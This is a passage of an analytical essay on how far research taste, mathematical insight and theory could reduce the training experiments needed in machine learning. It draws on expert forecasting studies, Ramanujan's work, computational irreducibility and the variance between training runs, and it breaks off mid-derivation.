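Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Researchers can also cause the result they predicted if they tune a favourite method more carefully than the baseline, since better settings alone can make it outperform the baseline. They also rarely find out whether an idea they rejected without testing would have worked.

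AI researchers that share everything they learn, as Davidson imagines, would have the same problem, because a company's records also leave out the rejected experiments, and a favourite method that got extra tuning will still look better than it should. To correct these errors, someone would have to run some experiments that the researchers expect to fail.

Even reliable intuition can become outdated. *Expertise as mental set* describes one study in which expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a new tax rule correctly, and another in which expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to new bidding rules. These results support Sourbut's point that taste becomes outdated. However, both studies involved sudden rule changes, and most new methods in machine learning are smaller changes than that.

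Kahneman and Klein also report evidence that human experts judge less accurately than their knowledge allows. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test, then made a simple formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people judge similar cases differently from one occasion to the next. An AI that knew no more than a good human researcher could therefore choose better experiments just by being more consistent.

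### How well academics forecast results

Seniority doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In DellaVigna and Pope (2017), *Predicting Experimental Results*, nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. The task had 18 versions with different incentives, such as more pay or a comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict how hard people would work in the other 15.

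The average of the academics' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics who had more citations or had worked on the topic were no more accurate than the others. The academics were better than students and online workers at predicting the level of effort, but no better at ranking the 15 versions from least to most effective, which is what matters for choosing an experiment.

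Some people forecast more accurately than others, but you couldn't tell which from their CVs. DellaVigna and Pope could identify good forecasters partly from how well they had predicted other versions of the task. The best fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, chosen this way, were 15% more accurate than the academics. A lab deciding whose taste to trust would do better to record its researchers' predictions than to go by seniority.

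Averaging people's forecasts could also save experiments. In each group, a typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the real ranking. By the earlier rule for choosing from 100 ideas, testing such a forecaster's top pick is about as good as running 4 random experiments. With a correlation of 0.77, it is about as good as running 23. The academics reached 0.77 by averaging their forecasts, without anyone becoming smarter. Copies of one AI model would gain less from averaging than different people do, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

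These results may not apply directly to machine learning. The academics spent only a few minutes on their forecasts and had little practice at predicting this task. DellaVigna and Pope think experts might have a bigger advantage in settings where detailed knowledge matters more, and training a language model is plausibly one of them.

### Beyond the human range

In these studies, the evidence that experts run better experiments is stronger than the evidence that they run fewer. Schunn and Anderson's specialists reached better conclusions, but the evidence that they ran fewer experiments was statistically weak, and they may not have used fewer volunteers. The clearest reduction in experiments was among the students who listed their hypotheses first, and they weren't experts. The human experts in *TasteVal* are a closer comparison for AI research because they work on machine learning.

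It is also hard to extrapolate from differences between people to the advantage a superhuman system would have over them, which depends on how close people already are to the fewest experiments the problem allows. Dunbar and Klahr give one BigTrak program for which the eight common hypotheses all predict different behaviour. Someone who had thought of all eight could find the rule by running that program once, whereas the theorists needed about nine experiments. On that problem, an ideal reasoner could improve on the theorists by much more than the theorists improved on the experimenters. In the memory study, the specialists ran only 2.8 experiments, so even a perfect researcher who still had to run one could reduce the number by less than a factor of three. Nobody knows which of these cases machine learning is more like.

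Human specialists also get much of their advantage from experiments that others have already run. The memory specialists knew to vary the kind of test because earlier researchers had found that it mattered. An AI researcher that had gone beyond what people had studied would have no such results to use. It would be more like Schraagen's experts from other areas, who knew how to design a study but not what would work in practice.

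## Whether insight like Ramanujan's carries over from mathematics to machine learning

Srinivasa Ramanujan seems to have got very far with little help from other people's results. In January 1913, when he was a clerk in Madras who had failed his college exams, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a letter with more than 120 results and almost no proofs. Some were unlike anything Hardy had seen, and he decided they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

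Ramanujan had so little training, yet saw deep facts that he couldn't prove, so one could argue that a mind far beyond any human's might see how to build a better model without testing it. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, an online discussion, comes close, but it is about an AI that proves theorems as Ramanujan did, not one that designs networks. Ramanujan is a better example of research taste than Yudkowsky's example of Einstein, because Einstein could state the principles he reasoned from, while Ramanujan couldn't coherently explain how he reached his results.

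### What Ramanujan saw in tables of numbers

Hardy's obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, reports that Ramanujan relied on numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians did. He found some of his best-known results this way, in the theory of partitions.

A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The mathematician Percy MacMahon had worked out how many partitions each number up to 200 has. Ramanujan noticed in MacMahon's table that every fifth count, starting with the count for 4, is a multiple of 5: 5, 30, 135, 490 and so on. He saw similar patterns for 7 and 11, and later found fairly simple proofs for 5 and 7.

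MacMahon had the same numbers as Ramanujan and, according to Hardy, was slightly quicker and more accurate at calculating them, but Ramanujan learned more from the table. That supports the view that skill multiplies the value of each experiment, although someone still had to calculate the table.

He also guessed a general rule for powers of 5, 7 and 11 that went beyond what MacMahon's table could support. The rule predicts, for example, that certain counts are multiples of 343 (7 × 7 × 7). The smallest number to which that prediction applies is 243, so he couldn't check it against the table. A longer table later showed that the prediction fails at 243 (Hardy, 1940, *Ramanujan*).

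Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematics program Mathematica, calls Ramanujan an experimental mathematician. In *Who Was Ramanujan?*, Wolfram points out that Ramanujan often used numerical approximations in arguments that led to exact results. It's harder to say how much calculation lay behind his strangest formulas. Hardy saw him almost every day for several years but rarely asked how he had found a theorem, and later regretted it.

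Some of those formulas are good evidence of insight. Ramanujan found two identities that neither he nor anyone Hardy consulted could prove, until Ramanujan came across a proof in an old journal in 1917. Other mathematicians restated one of them in terms of partitions, which are the ways of writing a whole number as a sum, ignoring order. It implies that every number has as many partitions into numbers that differ from each other by at least 2 as it has into numbers that end in 1, 4, 6 or 9. The number 9, for example, has five of each. Anyone can check small cases by hand, but suspecting the connection took unusual insight.

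### Where his insight failed

Ramanujan cared most about his results on prime numbers, and they were his biggest failure. He had a formula for the number of primes below any given number. He told Hardy that up to 100 million it would usually be exact and sometimes be off by 1 or 2. Hardy's book gives the errors Ramanujan reported for small numbers and the errors for much larger ones.

| Primes up to | True count | Error of the formula |
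|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | −0.1 |
| 300 | 62 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 168 | +0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | +30 |
| 10,000,000 | 664,579 | +88 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | +97 |

The formula is still remarkably good, with an error of less than 2 parts in 100,000 at 100 million. Hardy believed that Ramanujan had found it without knowing that Bernhard Riemann had published an equivalent one. But Ramanujan was wrong about its accuracy, and the small cases he reported didn't show this. An AI researcher could likewise be right that a method is good but wrong about how well it works in large models.

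Bruce Berndt's *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers* (1994) describes Ramanujan's argument as fascinating but unsound. The exact count of primes depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Infinitely many of these zeros are non-real complex numbers, and they make the count fluctuate around the smooth formula. Ramanujan assumed that all the zeros were real, so his theory left out the fluctuations.

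Another of his mistakes would have been hard to catch by calculation. He believed that as $y$ gets close to zero, this sum approaches $1/y$:

$$\ln 2\,\left(2e^{-2y} + 4e^{-4y} + 8e^{-8y} + \cdots\right)$$

A very similar integral does settle at 1, but the sum multiplied by $y$ never does, because it keeps wobbling by about one part in 100,000.

Even Carl Friedrich Gauss thought it very likely that another formula always overestimates the number of primes below a given number, and every count that anyone had made agreed with him. J. E. Littlewood then proved that the formula underestimates the count infinitely often. Hardy doubted that anyone would ever identify a single number where this happens. Reasoning had corrected a belief that every experiment had supported, and Hardy concluded that in this field "you can never be sure of the facts without the proof".

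Still, most of Ramanujan's claims turned out to be correct, and a lab would be very glad to have a researcher whose untested ideas mostly worked. Hardy called one of the false claims one of the most fruitful Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions. But Ramanujan couldn't always tell which of his ideas were wrong. He got much better at this in Cambridge, where Hardy taught him some of the theory he had missed.

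### What AI found in mathematics in 2026

AI systems can now make discoveries that look a lot like Ramanujan's. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Fable's counterexample, with $u = 1 + xy$, is:

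$$F(x,y,z) = \left(u^3z + y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\right)$$

This map can be undone near every point, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from the result which point it came from. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

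The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he points out that a map of this kind would normally have to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once, while each of its three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians later worked out why it works. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, which typically has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear expression, so three pairs give the same cubic. But if a pair changes only slightly, its factors also move only a little, and it is still clear which one was the linear expression. The multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally. Fable's map is this multiplication restricted to a particular three-dimensional set. Tao still has no fully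 satisfying geometric explanation of why that set has the right shape.

The Ramanujan argument would lead us to expect a correct answer that people could explain only later. But Tao's count makes only blind search implausible. A model could still have used reasoning to narrow the options and then tested many maps, since testing one takes only a short calculation.

Another advance, a series of records for elliptic curves, clearly depended heavily on search. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + Ax + B$, and mathematicians look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. They can combine known solutions to make new ones, and the curve's rank measures how many independent solutions they need to start with. In 2024, the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. It broke a record of 28 that had stood since 2006, according to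 Diehl's *New Rank 29 Elliptic Curve*. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so the new records are weaker evidence of machine insight than Fable's map.

A third case involves the 17 series for calculating 1/π that Ramanujan published in 1914. A team of people and an AI agent has now shown that all 17 belong to one family of formulas. *Unifying Structure for Ramanujan's 17 Series for 1/π*, by Shalyt, Leibtag and colleagues, describes how the agent scanned many candidates and checked results to more than 100 digits. One candidate gave the right number but was a different formula. The researchers then realised that their first guess about the type of function involved had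 misled them. After they corrected it and matched one series, the agent extended the method to all 17.

AI companies have compared their systems to Ramanujan before. DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021) opens with Ramanujan's intuition and describes how machine learning helped mathematicians find a new theorem about knots. But the researchers had trained a network on 2.7 million knots to see which properties were related. Their first conjecture failed on some knots they generated to test it, and they proved a revised version. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) objected that people had done this kind of experimental mathematics for decades, and that calling it guiding intuition was misleading.

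### Checking a theorem and checking a training recipe

A mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, and a correct proof covers every case. Ramanujan's proof that certain partition counts are multiples of 5 applies even to numbers so large that nobody will ever count their partitions. Shazeer found that gated blocks beat the standard one, but he showed this only for the data and model size he used. Other data or a larger model might give a different result, and chance affects every run.

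Mathematical experiments also need far fewer resources. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with laboratory work, where scientists must wait for reactions and cope with noise. Machine learning falls in between. Its experiments are digital, but one of Hugging Face's small test runs took about 300 GPU hours and would give a slightly different result with another seed, whereas the number of partitions of 9 is always 30. Ramanujan could therefore test a guess many times with very little effort, and an AI researcher with equally good insight would get far less practice from the same effort.

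A training run is also a calculation, so the difference isn't absolute. Once the code, the data, the seed and the way the chips round numbers are fixed, its result is as definite as the number of partitions of 200. There are nearly 4 trillion of those partitions, but nobody has to list them to count them, because Hardy and Ramanujan found a formula that gives the exact number. Ramanujan's success doesn't show whether similar shortcuts exist for training runs.

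Skill at mathematics may not bring research taste either. Sarah Wang reported in November 2026 that recent models scored near chance at picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

### The most mathematical parts of machine learning

Insight like Ramanujan's is most likely to help where researchers can state exactly what they want and check it cheaply. Numerical kernels, the small programs that do a network's arithmetic on a chip, are a good example. Suppose a program multiplies two square matrices with 4,096 rows each and then multiplies the result by a vector. If it multiplies the second matrix by the vector first, it gets the same answer, apart from rounding, with about 2,000 times less arithmetic:

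$$(AB)v = A(Bv)$$

Knowing this doesn't require training a network. Real kernels are harder to improve because their speed depends on the chip, but a researcher can run a new kernel, compare its output with a slower version's and time it, often within seconds.

The same trick also shows where mathematics isn't enough. Attention, the operation that lets a Transformer combine information from different tokens, multiplies three matrices, with a step called softmax between the two multiplications. Without softmax, a program could reorder the multiplications so that they take much less arithmetic on long texts, about 500 times less for 64,000 tokens and vectors of 128 numbers. But removing softmax changes the model, and algebra alone doesn't show whether the new model learns as well, so someone has to train it to find out.

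Optimizers, the rules that turn measured errors into updates to the weights, are less purely mathematical. In a simple case, theory can do all the work. Suppose the loss is a bowl that curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another. Plain gradient descent, which steps downhill in proportion to the slope, multiplies the remaining error in each direction by

$$1 - \eta h$$

at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02, or the error in the steep direction won't shrink. At that rate, the method needs about 230 steps to cut the error in the shallow direction a hundredfold. An optimizer that divides each update by the curvature would remove both errors in one step.

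A real network's loss has a far more complicated shape, its curvature changes during training, and each update relies on a noisy sample of the data. Mathematics can suggest a better optimizer and rule out some bad ones, but researchers still have to test the rest on networks.

Architecture is further from mathematics. A 2026 blog post, *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, argues that the most important ideas, including attention, came from insight into the problem rather than from searching through designs, and that testing new architectures takes enormous compute. If both points are right, a machine with Ramanujan's gifts might well think of the next such idea. But a lab would still need training runs to distinguish it from ideas that only looked as good, although better kernels would make those runs cheaper.

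## Whether the result of a training run can be worked out in advance

A training run is a calculation with a definite result, but there may be no way to find that result much sooner than by doing the run. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science*, and illustrates it with patterns that a person can begin drawing by hand on squared paper.

### A pattern with no known shortcut

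Start with a row of white squares and one black square in the middle. Each square in the next row gets its colour from the three squares above it. If the one directly above or the one above and to the right is black, the new square takes the opposite colour to the one above and to the left. Otherwise it copies the one above and to the left. These are the first five rows, with # for black:

```
. . . . # . . . .
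. . . # # # . . .
. . # # . . # . .
. # # . # # # # .
# # . . # . . . #
```

Mathematicians call a system like this a cellular automaton, and this one is Rule 30, one of 256 with rules of the same form. Its middle column looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle square in row 1,000,000 is to fill in all the rows above it, which means colouring roughly a trillion squares. The same square is much easier to work out for Rule 161. If you start it the same way, its middle squares are white in rows 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and black in all the others. A million isn't a power of two, so the square in row 1,000,000 is black.

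Wolfram believes that Rule 30 is irreducible but has no proof. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, he offers money to anyone who can settle whether a shortcut exists.

He also counted the colours in the first billion squares of the middle column and found 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. Someone who had guessed "half black" without running anything would have been off by 0.0025 percentage points. So the average can be easy to guess even when nobody knows a quick way to work out the colour of a single square.

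### Wolfram's argument about neural networks

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied the idea to training. He replaced neural networks with grids in which every cell follows one of two simple rules. To train a grid, he switched the rule in one random cell at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. In one test, he trained grids to produce a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. Training succeeded repeatedly, with a different arrangement of rules each time, and he could see no mechanism in most of them. A person can solve this problem by putting the second rule in one well-chosen cell, but training usually misses that solution.

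Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to perform the task. He expects no traditional "general science" of machine learning, because there is usually no simple account of how a trained network works.

Even if he is right, a developer may be able to predict how well a network will perform. Wolfram also trained grids to compute a simple function, using 50,000 random changes. Different sequences of changes led to different grids, but almost all the grids computed the function accurately. He could therefore have predicted that training would produce a working grid without knowing which one.

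He accepts that even an irreducible system has some features that are easy to predict, and that training loss curves in large networks are often smooth. He compares these curves to the behaviour of a gas. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about $10^{25}$ air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet a short formula gives the pressure, because pressure averages over all of them. If $N$ things vary independently, the random variation in their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which for the air in an office is about 3 parts in 10 trillion.

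Wolfram doubts that smooth curves reveal much about how a network processes information. But a developer choosing between two recipes often mainly wants to know the loss, which is an average over many pieces of text.

### Averages of irreducible systems

The gas analogy doesn't prove that every average is predictable, since the weights in a network depend on each other. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the idea on cellular automata. For each of the 256 rules, they looked for a way to blur the pattern so that the blurred version followed a rule of its own.

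Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its squares into groups of three and recorded only whether all three were black. These groups follow a very simple rule. Every three steps, a black group stays black only if both its neighbours were black too. A solid stretch of 300 black squares therefore loses a group at each end every three steps and is gone after 150 steps. Predicting this doesn't require working out the messy details around the stretch.

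Israeli and Goldenfeld managed this for 240 of the 256 rules, but not for Rule 30. For Rule 110, the only rule they knew to be irreducible, they got the trivial result that one combination of five squares never appears after the first row. So they showed that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that those features will be interesting. Their method also only finds exact predictions, so it missed the even split of colours in Rule 30.

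In machine learning, a prediction also has to be precise enough to show which option is better. The losses of Shazeer's eight feed-forward layers differed by only about 3%, so even a scientifically impressive theory that predicted each loss to within 3% would be useless for choosing between them.

There is already evidence that some questions about a training run can be answered without doing the full run. Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets using small runs, which usually gave the right ranking with a fiftieth of the computation. They still had to do the small runs, but the result means that training isn't irreducible in every respect.

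### Where tiny changes decide whether training works

If the learning rate is too high, training diverges, meaning the loss grows instead of shrinking. For a bowl-shaped loss, theory gives the exact learning rate above which this happens. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) studied this threshold in a real but tiny network.

The network had 272 weights in two layers, and he gave each layer its own learning rate. Each run trained it for 500 steps on 272 random examples, from the same starting weights but with a different pair of learning rates. He plotted each run as one dot in a picture, blue if training converged and red if it diverged. Each picture was 4,096 dots on a side, so it required nearly 17 million runs. He then zoomed in on the boundary between red and blue, doubling the magnification about 50 times.

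The boundary never became a smooth line. It showed new detail across more than ten orders of magnitude, so near the boundary, changing a learning rate by one part in ten billion can determine whether training works. He found the same in all six versions of the experiment, including one without any curved functions in the network and one with a single training example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which describes similar boundaries in small Transformers, reports that his boundaries had fractal dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth line has a fractal dimension of 1, and a filled area has one of 2.

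A fractal boundary can have a very simple cause. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a regular ripple to a simple loss function. The boundary becomes fractal when the ripple is rough enough that the loss no longer curves upwards everywhere.

Near the boundary, then, a researcher would probably have to do the run to learn which side a setting is on. But researchers rarely need to know that, because they can choose a slightly lower learning rate. Sohl-Dickstein found fractals only at the boundary, and some stretches of it aren't fractal. For instance, when the first layer's learning rate is very small, the problem becomes one that mathematicians can solve exactly.

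He points out that the best settings are usually near the edge of instability, so staying away from it may give worse results. How much worse depends on how close the best settings are to the edge, and experiments with repeated runs give some idea.

### How much luck there is in a training run

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small classifier to sort small photos into ten categories. He repeated the training 60,000 times with the same settings but different random seeds, and measured each run's accuracy on 10,000 test images. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

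To test whether the lucky networks were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average. He estimated that the networks' true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The rest of the spread came from the limited number of test images.

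Training runs are quite like a gas, whose overall behavior is easier to predict than the motion of any one molecule. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce the full variation between runs, although he found that this depends on how long training lasts. One test image was classified correctly by 36% of the networks, and nobody could have predicted which ones. But almost every network had nearly the same true accuracy.

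He could even predict the size of the spread without repeating any runs. For a classifier that chooses between two categories, with an error rate of $e$ on $n$ test images, the variance in measured accuracy is about:

$$\frac{e}{2n}$$

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. The formula was almost exactly right across 511 two-category tasks. A researcher who uses it can skip the runs otherwise needed to measure the noise.

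Jordan also varied the learning rate, doubling it from one group of 1,000 runs to the next. The best rate was 0.5. At 1.0, average accuracy was lower and the variance in true accuracy was about five times as large. He suspects that the best learning rate is generally the highest one at which luck doesn't make a real difference. If so, results at the best learning rate are still predictable, though results at a slightly higher rate may not be.

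Short runs were much noisier, so stopping early saves less compute than it seems. The table shows how many shorter runs it takes to measure an average as precisely as one full-length run.

| Passes through the training images | Standard deviation (points) | Runs needed | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.15 | 1 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 14 | 56 |

Cutting training to a quarter of its length saves more than half the compute, but cutting it to a sixteenth saves hardly any, even if the difference between two methods is as large in short runs as in long ones.

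Some kinds of training give unpredictable results even when they run to the end. Jordan trained BERT-Large, an older language model, 1,000 times to judge pairs of sentences. Measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points across runs. He estimated a standard deviation of 2.08 points for true accuracy, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the trained models. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Chance also had a larger effect when the test images differed in style from the training images, as sketches differ from photos.

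### Abilities that appear under some seeds and not others

A stable average can also hide an ability that some models have and others lack. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looks for this in two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Because training many large models from scratch would have taken too much compute, the researchers reset the upper layer of a finished model to random values and continued its training on one of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

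To score well on MMLU, a model needs knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format. At some sizes and mixtures, the scores fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one average. A smooth curve of average scores can therefore show a typical score that no model gets, because some models can do the task and others can't.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows such abilities during training. It uses Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The paper covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. The loss fell smoothly, but some abilities appeared suddenly, at a time that depended on the seed. They appeared when the model learned the attention patterns needed for the task, which determine the earlier words it draws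 on. Larger models were more likely to learn a given ability.

A good theory might predict that an ability will appear in 70% of runs, but predicting whether it will appear in the next run would be much harder. For a small experiment, the researcher usually wants the percentage, but a developer typically does only one final training run. However, the evidence comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. If larger models learn an ability more reliably, luck may matter less for that ability in the final run than in the experiments before it.

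### What noise costs

Suppose a researcher compares two methods by running each one $n$ times. The standard deviation between runs is $s$, and the true difference between the methods is $d$. The measured difference then has a standard error of:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

In a standard test at the 5% significance level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting that far, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for $n$ gives:

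$$n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \times \left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

If $s$ is 0.2 points and the true difference is 0.1 points, the researcher needs about 63 runs of each method, or 126 altogether. If the true difference is half as large, the researcher needs four times as many runs.

| True difference (points), if $s$ is 0.2 | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 |
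| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 251 |

Research taste is most useful for picking ideas with larger true gains. Someone who picks ideas with twice the true gain needs a quarter as many runs to confirm each one.

A good prior also reduces the number of runs needed to test a given idea. Suppose a new method either gains 0.1 points or gains nothing, and a researcher wants to be 95% sure which. Starting from 50%, the researcher needs as much evidence as about 47 runs of each method give on average. A researcher who starts out 80% sure of a gain needs only about 25 runs if there is one, but about 69 if there isn't. Researchers whose 80% predictions are right 80% of the time therefore need about 34 runs on average. That is a useful saving of a little over a quarter, but most of the runs are still needed.

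A paired design is another way to save runs. The researcher gives both methods the same seed, in the hope that they will have the same luck, and compares them pair by pair. If the results within a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of runs falls to:

$$15.7\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

If the results of paired runs had a correlation of 0.8, 13 pairs would be enough instead of 63. But if changing one bit is enough to produce the full variation between runs, changing the method probably is too. Sharing a seed would then leave the two results almost uncorrelated, and pairing would barely reduce the number of runs needed. Pairing may work better when training is short or the method changes late in training.

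A larger test set can save far more training runs. In Jordan's 64-pass runs, most of the noise came from the limited number of test images. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about 35 runs of each method with his 10,000 images, but only about 5 with 100,000. Testing a network on more images usually takes much less compute than training another network.

That wouldn't work for BERT-Large, where the differences between runs are real. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 79 runs of each method, or about 68 even with unlimited test questions. Abilities that appear at random also require many runs. If one method produces an ability in 50% of runs and another in 70%, telling them apart reliably takes about 90 runs of each. With a single run of each, the better method would win 35% of the time, the worse one would win 15%, and they would tie 50%.

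Better taste can't remove this noise, because it comes from the training itself. A theory that predicted the average over all seeds would remove the need to estimate it from runs. If the theory were accurate enough to detect a difference of 0.1 points, it could replace all 126 runs in the earlier example.

### The case for a theory of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of averages is on its way, which they call "learning mechanics" and model on physics. They agree with Wolfram about the details, and consider it all but hopeless to track individual parameters in a large network. Instead, they want to predict quantities such as the loss, much as the gas law predicts pressure.

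One reason for their optimism is that the whole training process can be observed. Engineers write the rule that updates a network's weights and can record every number at every step, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations. Simon and colleagues therefore think that training is hard to predict because it is complex, not because information is missing.

They also point to known regularities. For a bowl-shaped loss, training with learning rate $\eta$ diverges if the sharpest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. If it rises further, the weights swing back and forth, and the growing swings push them towards a flatter region, which brings the curvature back down. Theorists can now predict the average path of the weights through this process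 quite accurately.

Different networks can also end up alike. Image generators with different architectures, trained on the same kind of task, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This is some evidence against Wolfram's view that training finds one of many unrelated solutions. However, Simon and colleagues say that how similar two networks look can depend on the measure researchers use.

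For now, the theory has large gaps. Nobody can reliably work out from the data and the architecture how quickly loss will fall as a model grows, so researchers have to estimate that rate from actual runs. Theorists also don't know why the optimizers that developers use for language models work better than simpler ones. Simon and colleagues admit that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that engineers discovered most of their methods by trial and error.

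One of the five objections the paper answers is that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting networks are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. This is reasonable, but it shows only that past failure doesn't rule out a theory. Simon and colleagues expect progress on their ten main open questions over the next decade, which is slow compared with forecasts that AI will outperform the best human researchers in 2027.

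Critics also say that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory of language models will take a long time, but hope that theories of individual parts will be useful sooner. Such partial theories may be enough to save experiments, since a lab can skip the tests they cover and run only the others.

They are less convincing on the objection that a theory of weights and gradients is too far removed from what people care about, which is what a model can do. They compare their theory to physics and other researchers' work on networks to biology or psychology, and they think all these levels are necessary. But if abilities appear at random while the loss falls smoothly, a developer could know the loss in advance and still have to train the model to find out what it can do.

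Some critics would rather have a theory of data. Simon and colleagues think researchers need both, and list a theory of natural data among their open questions. This gap greatly affects how many experiments a lab needs, because many of them compare sets of training text, and a theory that treats the data as given can't be used to choose between those sets.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning on its own, and expect people and AI to make the breakthroughs together. They wrote this in April 2026, three months before Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, so they may have underestimated what AI can contribute. But even a brilliant theorist would need measurements for a theory to explain. The first advice Simon and colleagues give newcomers is to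 do experiments often, because experiments test assumptions and reveal what a theory has left out.

They also reply that theory is already useful. Their examples include scaling laws and rules for carrying a learning rate over from a small model to a large one. Both have changed which experiments developers run.

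## Theory that has replaced tuning in deep learning

Theory most clearly saves experiments when it provides rules for settings that a developer has to choose before training starts. One of the oldest such rules determines how large a network's random starting weights should be.

Each unit in a layer multiplies its $n$ inputs by $n$ weights and adds up the results. While the weights are random, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one term. If a layer has 256 inputs, and the inputs and weights have a typical size of 1, its outputs have a typical size of 16. Ten such layers would make the numbers about a trillion times larger, and training would fail. Dividing the weights by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives them a variance of $1/n$, keeps the outputs the same size as the inputs. With ReLU, which sets about half of the numbers to zero,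 the variance has to be $2/n$. Without that factor of two, the numbers would shrink about 33,000-fold over 30 layers.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the classic versions of this rule to papers from 2010 and 2015. Developers can now calculate a workable starting size with a one-line formula instead of searching for the size at every width.

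### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A network's width is the number of units in its layers, and wider networks usually need a lower learning rate. Developers had noticed this in practice. GPT-3's developers, for example, lowered the rate as their models grew. Greg Yang and Edward Hu found a more exact rule while studying what happens as networks become infinitely wide. They called it maximal update parametrization, or μP, and with several colleagues turned it into a tuning method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

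The output of a unit in a hidden layer, one between the first and the last, is a sum over the whole width $n$ of the layer before it:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, rescales the updates so that one step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however steep the slope. The output therefore changes by:

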